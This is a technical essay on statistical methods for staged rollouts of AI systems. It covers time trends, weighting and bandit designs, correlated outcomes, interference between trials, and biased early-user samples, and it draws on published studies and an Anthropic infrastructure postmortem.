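### Old controls in clinical trials

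In a medical platform trial, treatments join and leave while a shared control group continues. Patients who joined the control group before a treatment was added are that treatment's non-concurrent controls. Statisticians have studied how much a trial can gain from using them.

Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, analyse a trial that starts with treatment 1 and a control and adds treatment 2 in a second period. Their model uses treatment 1, which ran in both periods, to estimate how conditions changed. The control group's result in period 2 is then estimated as

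(1 − ϱ) × (control mean in period 2) + ϱ × (control mean in period 1 + change in treatment 1's mean).

The weight ϱ depends on the group sizes. When the control and treatment 1 have the same number of patients in both periods, ϱ is 0.25 and the variance of the control estimate falls by 25%. The estimate is unbiased whatever the shape of the trend, if the trend affects all groups equally on the model's scale.

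If treatment 1's results fell by 4 points for reasons specific to that treatment, the formula would lower the control estimate by 1 point and make treatment 2 look 1 point better. Letting treatment 1 have its own trend removes this risk, but the old controls then contribute nothing to the estimate, so the whole gain from using them depends on assuming equal trends. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual model also requires equal trends in the odds of success, and the two-stage rollout above would violate this. Both systems lost 20 points, but the baseline's odds fell by a factor of about 3.5 and the candidate's by about 3.9.

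*Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, König and colleagues, 2022) reports that two other well-known methods also use all the treatment groups to estimate the trend, so they share the central assumption. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) proposes further models to adjust for the trend.

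Regulators have offered little guidance on non-concurrent controls. Nguyen, Kästel and colleagues (2026), in *The use of complex clinical trials*, cite a review that found only four guidelines mentioning them. Just one made a recommendation, which was to avoid them because of possible drift. Nguyen and colleagues add that a trial can itself cause drift, because new treatments or published interim results may attract different patients.

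Old controls are most useful when patients are scarce, as in a trial of liver disease that requires two biopsies from each patient. They help little in a staged rollout, where baseline trials are plentiful and add little to the variance of the comparison. When the candidate gets 5% of the trials, the adjustment would lower the total variance by little more than 1%. The adjustment also requires another candidate that ran in both periods, which most rollouts don't have.

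### Minimum shares and weights

If an allocation rule keeps changing the shares, an analyst can correct the success rates by weighting each outcome by the inverse of its assignment probability. Hait used the same idea to correct for an uneven choice of test cases. In stage 1 of the example, the candidate had a 10% chance of getting each request, so each of its successes counts as 10. In stage 2 it had a 50% chance, so each success counts as 2. The weighted total is 900 × 10 + 3,500 × 2 = 16,000 out of 20,000 requests, or 80%. The same calculation gives 78% for the baseline, so the weighted rates show the candidate's true advantage of 2 points.

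The software must record the probability it used to choose a system for each request, and neither system's probability can be zero. Very small probabilities also cause problems, because a single outcome from a system chosen with a probability of 0.1% counts as 1,000 outcomes. Setting a minimum probability for each system limits how much any outcome can count. With a minimum of 5%, no outcome counts as more than 20.

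A minimum share means that some requests always go to the worse system. In the running example, a 5% minimum means 5 fewer successes a day if the two systems' success rates differ by one percentage point. While the candidate is unproven, its minimum share must also fit within the safety budget, and a rule such as Conservative UCB must be able to override it.

For a reliable system, weighting failures gives a much more precise estimate than weighting successes. In the two-stage example, weighting successes gives an estimated difference with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, because the total changes whenever the candidate happens to receive a few more requests than expected. Weighting failures reduces the standard deviation to about 0.8 points, close to that of the analysis by stage. The advantage of weighting failures is even larger when both systems succeed 99% of the time.

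### Mixing a bandit with random assignment

Liang and Bojinov (2024), in *An Experimental Design for Anytime-Valid Causal Inference on Multi-Armed Bandits*, build the minimum share into the allocation rule. With two systems, their mixture design assigns trial t to the candidate with probability

δₜ/2 + (1 − δₜ)pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability that any chosen bandit algorithm would use. In effect, the software tosses a fair coin for a fraction δₜ of requests and lets the bandit decide the rest. The team chooses δₜ in advance. If it is always 0.1, each system keeps at least 5% of requests.

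The team can also let δₜ shrink as the test goes on, but it must shrink more slowly than t^(−1/4). The weight on a single outcome then grows more slowly than t^(1/4), which keeps a few rare assignments from dominating the average. For example, δₜ = t^(−0.24) gives each system at least 17% of requests at trial 100, 5.5% at trial 10,000 and 1.8% at trial one million.

Under this condition, Liang and Bojinov prove that the weighted estimates support a confidence sequence, a series of intervals meant to contain the true average effect at every trial. They treat the result each system would have on each request as fixed in advance and only the assignments as random, so success rates need not be stationary. The proof requires bounded outcomes, enough continuing variation, and no effect of one trial's assignment on another trial's outcome. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that it approaches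 exactness as the sample grows but is not exact for a small canary.

At each trial, mixing adds an expected loss of

δₜ × (the bandit's expected outcome − the average of the two success rates).

If the bandit always picks the better of two systems whose success rates differ by one percentage point, a constant δₜ of 0.1 results in 5 fewer successes per 10,000 requests. A shrinking δₜ results in about 7 fewer in the first 10,000.

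In simulations with fixed success rates of 20% and 80%, or 60% and 80%, ordinary Thompson sampling produced intervals that missed the true effect too often. The mixture design kept its error rate at the intended level, and its intervals were almost as narrow as those from assigning every trial by coin toss. When the rates were 20% and 30%, the coin-toss design typically reached a conclusion 275 trials sooner, and in one run 3,895 trials sooner.

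Liang and Bojinov also tested a reversal. The treatment succeeded 80% of the time for the first 500 trials and 10% after that, while the control stayed at 20%. The intervals followed the average effect, though the reversal greatly reduced the bandit's rewards. But that average covers the whole test so far. The treatment became 10 points worse than the control at trial 501, yet the average effect didn't turn negative until after trial 3,500, because 500 trials with a gain of 60 points offset 3,000 trials with a loss of 10. A correct interval for this average could therefore have shown the treatment ahead long after it had become harmful. To detect a reversal, a team also needs an estimate from recent trials alone.

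The design doesn't limit early exposure either. With t^(−0.24), a fair coin decides the first trial, and the candidate gets at least 720 of the first 10,000 requests on average even if the bandit never chooses it. A team could replace the fair coin with one that picks the candidate 5% of the time. The proof only needs each version's probability of being chosen to have a lower limit that shrinks slowly enough, so it should still work, though with wider intervals.

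### Learning through a shared trend

Qin and Russo put the trend into the bandit's own model. In its simplest form, the expected result of system i at time t is

aᵢ + eₜ,

where aᵢ is the system's own level and eₜ is an effect that both systems share. The rule starts with normal priors, including one for how quickly eₜ can change. After each result it updates all these quantities together, and it then applies Thompson sampling to the systems' averages over the whole period. In the two-stage example, such a model would see both systems fall by 20 points and attribute the fall to eₜ. Qin and Russo call the rule deconfounded Thompson sampling.

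The model can also include separate effects for each system on each day, so the advantage may vary in ways the team anticipated. The more variation the prior allows, the longer the team has to wait. If Sunday may differ from every other day, the team can't determine which system is better over a full week from Monday trials alone, however many it runs. Qin and Russo's bound on regret reflects this. For k options, it is of order √(k/precision), ignoring logarithms. Precision here is the inverse of the uncertainty that would remain about an option if the team had tried it on every trial so far.

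They simulated a week of very different days, with 100 trials a day. Their rule and equal allocation both found a nearly optimal option by the end of the week, but their rule lost less along the way. Ordinary Thompson sampling often failed to find a good option, although it succeeded when the same days came in shuffled order. A version of UCB with the correct model of the days also failed. Its uncertainty about the coming days kept one option's upper bound so high that it sometimes used only that option for an entire day, and it never learned how the others would have done that day. So even with a correct model of the trend, a rule has to keep trying each plausible option under each set of conditions.

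The simulation favoured the method because the data came from the model it assumed. The ASOS benchmark of Che and colleagues is a harder test because its daily changes came from real experiments. Top-two Thompson sampling, a variant that explores more, beat an equal split in only 51.8% of the settings. Che and colleagues' own method, which plans the remaining allocations after each batch, did so in 60.5%. An equal split is therefore hard to beat when effects change daily, even for methods designed for such changes.

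For a rollout, Qin and Russo's rule would also need a cap on the candidate's share, because the rule has no safety budget and would start the candidate at 50% if the prior favoured neither system. If the advantage might change later, the rule would also need a minimum share for each system, because it can reduce the apparent loser's share almost to zero.

### When the advantage itself changes

*Online Learning for Non-Stationary A/B Tests* (Muñoz Medina, Vassilvitskii and Yin, 2018) presents a method for cases where the better version changes from time to time. The method scores each version over many overlapping stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 trials and so on. For each stretch still in progress, it adds up how much better each version has done than the versions actually used, then uses the version with the highest total in any stretch. Totals over short stretches respond quickly to a change, and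 totals over long ones are less sensitive to chance.

The method assumes that you can see both versions' results at every step. This is realistic if each step is a batch of requests that both versions share, or if the other version runs in shadow. If the best version changes N times in T steps and the smallest gap between the versions is Δ, the bound on regret is of order N²(log T)³/Δ³. With a gap of one percentage point, 1/Δ³ is a million, so the bound is useless for an ordinary rollout between two reliable systems. The method did well in the paper's own experiments, but it has no safety budget.

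The candidate's advantage can also change as users learn how to use it. Suppose people fail with it on 3% of requests in their first week and 1% after that, while experienced users of the baseline fail on 1.5%. The rollout covers 5% of users in the first week, 20% in the second and 50% in the third. Newcomers then make up 100%, 75% and 60% of the candidate's users, so its failure rates are 3%, 2.5% and 2.2%. It looks worse than the baseline at every stage, although it is better for people who have used it for more than a week.

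Neither a concurrent control nor analysis by stage corrects this, because the baseline's users are not beginners. The team can instead follow the first 5% of users separately and compare them with the baseline in the third week, when they fail on only 1% of requests. This requires randomising by user and keeping each user on the same version. The early failures still harm users and count against the safety budget, even if they are little evidence of long-run performance. Learning can also hide a problem, for example if users are careful at first and later stop checking the candidate's answers.

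(Changes in who the users are raise separate questions about early adopters.)

### Three faults at Anthropic

The quality of a deployed AI system's answers can change even when nobody has released a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made answers from its Claude models intermittently worse in August and early September 2025.

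The first began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change caused more to be misrouted. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished extending it to other platforms later that month.

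The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally caused very unlikely output, such as Thai characters in an English answer, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September. The third came from new code for choosing each next piece of text, which exposed a compiler bug. A workaround from December 2024 had masked the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic reversed this change for one model on 4 September and for another, Opus 3, on 12 September. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until that day.

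According to the postmortem, about 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. This is consistent with the much smaller share of requests that were misrouted. At a constant rate of 0.8%, someone with 45 independently routed requests would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. In practice the rate was higher in late August, and follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had many bad answers. The postmortem dates the release behind the third fault to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. It also doesn't estimate how much worse the affected answers were, so nobody can work out the total harm from these figures.

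Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations and deployed changes to small canary groups first. It admits that the evaluations were too noisy and did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. The third fault appeared only with certain configurations and batch sizes, so it could easily have gone unnoticed in a small canary group.

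In the running example, the first fault would be hard to detect from failure counts. Suppose misrouting raised the failure rate of affected requests by 10 percentage points. If it affected 0.8% of the 10,000 daily requests, it would add 8 failures a day to the usual 100, which already vary by about 10. Detecting this reliably would take about ten days, even if the normal rate were known exactly. If misrouting affected 16% of requests, it would add 160 failures a day and be obvious within a day. Anthropic has far more traffic than this, so its main difficulty was probably measuring quality rather than collecting enough requests.

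A concurrent baseline might not have helped either. If both systems run on the faulty servers, both get worse and the comparison may show no difference. If only the candidate runs on them, the team will blame the new model for a server fault. A better check is to send a fixed set of test cases through the live servers at regular intervals. Because the cases don't change, a lasting drop in scores suggests a problem with the system or the grader rather than harder requests. Anthropic announced that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. But a routing fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect only about eight of 1,000 daily test requests, so such checks also need scoring that can detect subtle damage.

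### A candidate that changes during the test

Teams often fix problems they find during a canary. Suppose a candidate has failed on 20 of 2,000 requests, and an engineer corrects a bug that caused 8 of the failures. The corrected version hasn't handled any requests yet, and the correction may have introduced new faults, so its failure rate may differ from the 0.6% obtained by removing those 8 failures.

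Lonkar requires a fresh sample whenever test results have been used to modify the candidate. This rule covers anything that shapes an agent's behaviour, including its model, prompts, memory, tools and workflow. Lonkar also measures again, for every new candidate, how well an automatic grader agrees with a more trusted one, because a change in the style of the answers can affect that agreement.

For a canary, this means that a changed candidate counts as a new one, so its confidence bounds and e-process start again. The safety budget should not start again, because users have already suffered the losses. A team that renewed a budget of 100 lost successes for each of ten corrected versions could lose 1,000 successes in one rollout. The permitted error also has to cover all the versions together, as it does for Lindon's agents, which edit a program and launch one canary after another. Lonkar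 divides the permitted error among the successive candidates.

The rule takes a lot of time to follow when changes are small and frequent. Restarting a four-day test because someone corrected a spelling mistake seems excessive, though the old results can still help in planning the new test. But the engineers at Anthropic also believed that their changes would not reduce the quality of answers. A reasonable exception would cover only changes that cannot affect answers or actions, such as a new button colour on a staff dashboard.

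An agent that updates its memory after each task can't satisfy the rule without losing the ability being tested. The team could freeze the memory for the canary, but then the result would apply only to the frozen version. Or the team could define the candidate as the agent together with its method of updating, and test many separate copies from the same starting point. The results would show how such agents develop during the test, but would give no guarantee for a copy that has been learning for longer.

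### Sampling the baseline after full release

After the candidate takes over, the team can keep sending a small share of requests to the old baseline as a concurrent control. If success later falls, the team can then tell whether harder requests or the new system caused it. Going back to the baseline helps only if the new system is the cause.

In the running example, suppose the new system's success rate falls from 99% to 98% while the baseline's stays at 99%. With 5% of requests on the baseline, a single planned comparison needs about a day and a half of data to detect the gap with 80% power. With 1%, it needs about six days. Continued sampling also shows that the baseline still works, which a team would otherwise learn only during an emergency.

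The main drawback is that some users get the older system, which may be worse. If its success rate is one percentage point lower, a 5% share causes about 1,800 extra failures a year. The team also has to maintain and secure two systems. If the new system was released to remove a serious danger, deliberately exposing some users to the old one is hard to defend.

Counting failures is a faster way to notice trouble than keeping a permanent baseline share. If the success rate falls from 99% to 98%, daily failures double from 100 to 200, and the team can see this in an ordinary count within a day. The team could then bring back the baseline for half of all requests and learn in about nine hours whether the baseline does better. This approach sends no requests to the baseline until there is an alarm, but the baseline must be able to start at short notice. It also misses a slow decline relative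 to the baseline if easier requests keep the overall failure count steady.

Over several releases, the team must also decide which old system to keep for comparison. If each version may be half a point worse than the one it replaces, ten releases can lower the success rate by five points without any comparison failing. Lonkar guards against this by comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference version and requiring a separate test whenever the reference changes, so that the permitted losses add up to a known limit. The team can test the reference offline, without exposing users to it.

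For most systems, the best compromise is to keep sending a small share of requests to the baseline for a few weeks after full release, long enough to include weekly cycles and users' first experiences. After that, the team can keep the baseline ready to run and regularly test it on copies of current requests. A longer live comparison is justified where conditions change quickly and the old system is nearly as good as the new one.

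## When one outcome affects or resembles another

Even if success rates never change during a rollout, the trials may not be independent. Outcomes are correlated when they share a cause. For example, if one user asks mostly about tax law and both systems do poorly on those questions, that user's requests will tend to fail together. Interference occurs when one trial changes the outcome of another, such as when a coding agent breaks a file that other agents need.

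Correlation between outcomes mainly makes a team too confident. If the software assigns users at random, the estimated difference between the systems is right on average but varies more than the usual formulas imply. Interference can make the estimate wrong on average, and a larger sample then only makes the team more confident in the wrong figure.

### The design effect

Suppose n requests come from n/m users, with m requests each. Every outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes from the same user have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². Different users are independent. The total for one user then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms:

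variance of one user's total = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding this up over n/m users and dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information.

If the 10,000 requests in the running example come from 500 users with 20 requests each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The effective sample size is about 3,450, and the standard deviation of the observed success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.17 percentage points. For a system that fails on 1% of requests, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one of a user's requests fails, any other request from that user has about an 11% chance of failing, compared with 1% overall.

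Collecting more requests from the same users helps little. With 40 requests from each of 500 users, the effective sample size is only about 4,080. More requests per user can never raise it above 5,000, which is the number of users divided by the within-user correlation of 0.1. The same total number of requests from 1,000 users, at 20 each, would give an effective sample size of about 6,900. Heavy users also reduce the effective sample size. If 50 of the 500 users send 110 requests each and the rest send 10 each, the design effect is 7.4 and the effective sample size is about 1,350.

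Correlation also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. After 10,000 independent trials without a severe failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. Replacing 10,000 with 3,450 raises the bound to 0.087%, but Kaur regards this substitution as a rough shortcut. A beta-binomial model, which here lets failure rates vary from user to user, is more principled. With the same ρ, it gives a bound of about 0.055%.

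The design effect applies in full to a comparison if the software keeps each user on one system, as in Uber's framework. If the software instead randomly chooses a system for each request, each user's requests go to both systems, and the variance of the estimated difference is the same as for independent trials.

### Uber's false alarms

Feng and Zhao, data scientists at Uber, describe how correlation affected the company's rollout monitor. They tried three tests, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5% under continuous monitoring. An ordinary t-test gave false alarms 50% of the time. A sequential likelihood ratio test that allowed for repeated looks but treated sessions as independent gave them just over 30% of the time, because sessions from the same user were highly correlated. Adding a "delete-a-group jackknife" to the sequential test brought the false-alarm rate down to 5%.

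A grouped jackknife divides the data into groups, leaves out one group at a time and recalculates the estimate. The variation among these estimates shows how uncertain the full estimate is. If all of a user's sessions are in the same group, this measure of uncertainty accounts for the correlation between them. At Uber, correcting for correlation removed slightly more of the excess false alarms than correcting for repeated checks of the results did.

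For a test with one planned analysis, clustered standard errors do the same job. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for tests of language models in which questions come in related groups, or clusters. If SE is the usual standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the mean score, then

clustered SE² = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. The formula doesn't require an estimate of ρ. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the usual one. DROP's 9,622 questions were therefore worth only about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats the same questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

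The method needs many clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50. It notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. A canary whose 500 requests come from 25 users has only 25 clusters, which is below the minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated clustered questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

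### Repeated tasks and shared faults

Measured correlations between the outcomes of AI systems are often far higher than 0.1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their AI agents 64 times on each question from two benchmarks. The correlation between runs of the same question was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents. At a correlation of 0.7, 64 runs of one question give about as much information as 1.4 runs on different questions.

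For a fixed total number of runs, new questions therefore reduce the standard error more than repeats do. In Mustahsan and colleagues' example, four runs of 100 questions give a 68% smaller standard error than 40 runs of 10 questions. But their basic formula for confidence intervals contradicts this advice by treating all runs as independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the formula would make the interval almost six times too narrow.

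The same problem arises in a rollout when a customer's software sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. It also affects automatic graders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. More ratings from the same grader will therefore do little to correct its mistakes.

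Copies of one model can share errors too. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from 5 copies to 40 brought no clear improvement. The design effect predicts this, because at that correlation the equivalent number of independent forecasters can't exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations, since models learn from much of the same text.

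*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how many faults the models share, because a surprising event makes even good forecasters wrong in the same direction. They are still a reason not to count approval from another company's model as independent confirmation that an answer is right.

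Copies that handle unrelated requests can still fail nearly independently, because each request may expose a different weakness. But a common trigger can make them fail together. If a candidate mishandles dates on the last day of the month, every copy will fail on that day, and even a million trials on other days won't reveal the fault.

Outcomes can also be correlated because requests share a server. In the misrouting fault at Anthropic, the affected share of requests peaked at 16% overall but at only 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. In such a case, the platform may be a larger source of correlation than the user.

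### Conversations and memory

In a conversation, each answer can change the next request. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a better model score lower. People ask a baseline and a candidate to draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the candidate succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the baseline on 30%. The candidate's routine drafts are also more often excellent, which encourages users to try something difficult next. Of every 90 users who continue with each model, 80 give the candidate a difficult second request and 10 give the baseline one. The candidate then succeeds on 72% of second requests and the baseline on 83%.

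If both systems had received the baseline's mix of second requests, the candidate would have been 4.4 points better. The harder mix lowered its result by 15.6 points, which left it 11.1 points behind. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the two groups of users start out alike but then make different requests. After a full release, users would presumably react the same way, so the live test predicts the overall success rate correctly, but it is misleading about which model is better at the same task. Li recommends measuring success separately for each important type of request.

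Li also uses a simple linear model to show that longer conversations make the estimate more precise if the feedback between user and system is weak. If the feedback is strong, the variance grows with every turn, because early chance events affect everything that follows. The variance can't grow without limit when scores are 0 or 1, but the result is a good reason not to count the turns of a long conversation as separate trials.

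Memory carries such effects from one conversation to another. If the baseline and the candidate share a store of notes about each user, a false note from the candidate may cause the baseline to fail weeks later. Effects can also carry over through what people remember. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) analyses judges whose response to AI advice changes with experience, and proves that advice in one case then affects decisions in later ones. A test that reshuffles the cases can miss this effect because the judge's average exposure to advice stays the same.

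### Shared files, exploits and training data

Suppose agents work on shared files. The baseline alone fails on 1% of tasks. The candidate's extra mistakes on its own tasks add half a percentage point to its failure rate, and it also damages files that all the agents need. The damage grows with the candidate's share and would add two percentage points at full release.

| Candidate's share | Baseline's failure rate | Candidate's failure rate | Measured difference |
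|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | – | – |
| 5% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |
| 100% | – | 3.5% | – |

The effect of full release is the difference between giving everyone the candidate and giving everyone the baseline. Here it is 2.5 points, five times the measured difference at either stage. If the candidate handles 5% of 10,000 daily tasks, the measured difference implies 2.5 extra failures a day, but the actual number is 12.5. Of these, 9.5 happen to people using the baseline, so a safety budget that counts only the candidate's trials will miss most of the harm.

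An exploit can also spread from one user to many. Suppose each request to the candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a trick that gets around the safeguards, and hundreds of people copy the trick once someone posts it online. A ten-day canary with 5,000 trials has only about a 5% chance of revealing it, whereas full release would reveal it after about ten days on average. The copied attacks would be hundreds of real failures but evidence of only one weakness. If the trick also works on the baseline, both failure rates rise, and the comparison may show no difference. Kaur similarly counts a hundred test prompts from one expert as a single trial when each prompt builds on the last.

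Systems that keep learning can affect each other through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) cites a field experiment in which a changed algorithm recommended newer content to some users. Users of the unchanged algorithm also began consuming more new content, because the two algorithms learned from the same data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) predicts that this kind of sharing will shrink the measured difference, since the control group gets part of the treatment.

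Li, Wang and Wang prove that sharing data can even reverse the result of an A/B test. They consider a greedy algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, so its expected regret grows in proportion to the length of the test. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it learns from the other's experiments without running any itself, and its regret stays below a constant. The test then favours the greedy algorithm, although it would do worse after full release. Tests of AI assistants that learn from a common pool of feedback could have the same problem.

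A staged rollout can partly check whether a comparison ranks two algorithms correctly. If overall performance falls as the apparently better algorithm gets more traffic, Li, Wang and Wang treat this as a sign that the ranking is wrong. The check requires nothing extra, but a time trend affecting both algorithms could produce the same fall. Lowering the algorithm's share of traffic and then raising it again would help to separate the two explanations, provided that the interference fades quickly.

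### Assigning whole groups

The usual remedy for interference is to give people who might affect one another the same system. Assigning systems by user keeps each user's conversations and personal memory on one system, and assigning them by organisation does the same for shared files. Neither method stops an exploit from spreading between organisations. Algorithms that would otherwise learn from the same data also need separate data sets. Li, Wang and Wang point out that separating the data slows learning, especially for a system with a small share of users.

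Assigning larger groups also reduces precision. With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, assignment by user needs 2.9 times as many requests as assignment by request for the same precision. If the 10,000 requests come from 50 organisations with 200 requests each, even a correlation of 0.05 cuts the effective sample size to about 910. A 5% share would be only two or three organisations, so one unusual organisation could determine the result, and a few would bear most of the harm.

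Medical researchers often face this problem, and they use cluster trials, which randomise whole groups such as hospitals. *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) examines cluster trials of machine-learning models that advise doctors. Doctors' trust in a model depends on its record with other patients, so its output for one patient can affect the care of the next. Because such trials are slow and expensive and developers keep updating their models, Chen and Oberst show how to use an old trial to bound the effect of a version it didn't include.

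When the new version gives the same output for a patient as a tested model did, the old trial shows what usually follows. If the new version is more accurate, the outcome is assumed to be at least as good, because doctors will trust the new version more. If no tested model gave that output, the outcome could be anything.

The simulation has four equally common types of patient. One tested model alerts doctors to type 2, and another to types 3 and 4. There are also two untested updates. Update A alerts doctors to types 2, 3 and 4, and update B to type 2 and type 1, which no tested model covered. Update B predicts disease more accurately (62.5% against 47.5%), but only 48% of its patients survive, compared with 71% for update A. Alerts do little for type 1 patients, perhaps because doctors already watch them closely. If the old trial is large enough, its data place survival between about 70%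 and 83% for update A and between 36% and 63% for update B. These ranges don't overlap, so the old trial is enough to choose between the updates.

Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models in the same trial, because this covers more outputs and lets researchers check the assumption about accuracy, but it leaves fewer hospitals for each model. Their method suits models with a few possible outputs, such as an alert or no alert, rather than models that write free text. They also calculate confidence intervals as if patients were independent, so a trial in a few hospitals would need a correction for clustering.

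### Switching everyone at once

When all users affect one another, they can't be divided into groups that don't influence each other. A switchback design instead randomly chooses one system for everyone in each block of time. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, describe a ride service that tests two fares on 20,000 requests, divided into 20 blocks of 1,000. The company gets 20,000 outcomes but only 20 independent assignments.

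Effects can carry over from one block to the next, for example when one fare changes where the drivers are. If carryover lasts for 200 requests, Liu and Zhong's test drops the first 200 of each block, a fifth of the data. If it lasts for 1,000, the company has to combine blocks into pairs and can use only pairs in which both blocks had the same fare. On average, that leaves five of the ten pairs. Five pairs have only 32 possible assignments, so the p-value can't fall below about 3%, however large the effect is. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off between switching frequently, which keeps the two systems' conditions similar over time, and using longer blocks, which lets carryover fade.

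A switchback test is a poor choice for a candidate that might fail badly, because everyone gets the candidate at once. In the running example, a candidate that fails every request would mean about 990 fewer successes in one block of 1,000 requests. Switchbacks also can't handle lasting effects, because users who learn an exploit while the candidate is running will still know it when the baseline returns.

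### Whole trajectories as trials

Another fix is to change what counts as a trial. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should analyse the whole trajectory of an interaction, including the prompts, answers, tool results and user's reactions. A coding task with 30 steps then counts as one success or failure, no matter how the steps affect one another.

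Treating a whole session as one trial leaves fewer trials, and the team has to set new failure limits. If a session has five independent requests and each succeeds 99% of the time, about 4.9% of sessions contain a failure, so a 1% limit per request can't also serve as the limit per session. Different sessions from one user may still be correlated, in which case the trial has to be everything that user does during the test. A score that arrives only at the end of a trial can't prevent harm during it, so an agent that can delete files still needs a check on each action.

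E-processes can also be updated once per trajectory. In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a benchmark for models that read price charts, Wang (2026) proposes using an e-process to decide, after each episode rather than each query, whether to stop testing. A rollout monitor could likewise update its evidence once per session. Failures within a session could then depend on one another without causing extra false alarms, as long as each new session's expected multiplier, given the earlier sessions, is at most 1.

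### What an e-process leaves open

An e-process tests a claim about each trial given the history, not about average performance. In the earlier example, where users retry twice after a failure, an alarm would be valid evidence that the failure rate given the history sometimes exceeds 1%, but it would be wrong to conclude that the average rate does. To estimate the average, the team needs a method that accounts for clusters, such as Miller's standard errors.

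A valid e-process also doesn't show what will happen after full release. Suppose the candidate in the shared-file example is as good as the baseline at its own tasks but still damages files. At a 5% share, each system fails on 1.1% of its tasks. Lindon and Malek's test, which is based on which system each failure comes from, will correctly find no evidence of a difference, however long it runs. But at full release, the failure rate will be 3%. To predict this increase, the team would have to find several groups that share no files with one another and give the candidate to everyone in some of them.

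## Early users, late reports and unrecorded harm

Even if success rates are steady and trials are independent, a rollout provides evidence only about the people who have used the candidate and the harms that somebody has recorded. A team that expands the rollout on that evidence has to assume that later users will resemble early ones and that reports of harm will arrive before the next decision.

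### How early users can differ

In a random canary, the first 5% of users are a fair sample of all users. If a developer instead picks the users or lets volunteers sign up, the early group may use the system for different things than other users do. Suppose an assistant gets programming questions and requests for personal advice. The baseline fails on 1% of each, while the candidate fails on 0.5% of the programming questions and 2% of the requests for advice. Programming makes up 90% of requests in an early-access programme but only 30% of requests overall.

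| | Early access | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programming questions | 90% | 30% |
| Candidate's failure rate | 0.65% | 1.55% |
| Baseline's failure rate | 1% | 1% |

The candidate fails about a third less often than the baseline in early access, but about 50% more often after full release. Randomly assigning the two systems within the programme would not reveal this reversal, because the comparison would be correct only for the programme's mix of requests. More requests with the same mix would only make the team more certain of the 0.65% figure.

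Research on replayed conversations gives some idea of how much the choice of users matters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study by Williams and colleagues, compares two sources of conversations for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even the ChatGPT sample left out large business customers, conversations with attached files, software using OpenAI's programming interface (API), and anyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best describe the traffic that remained.

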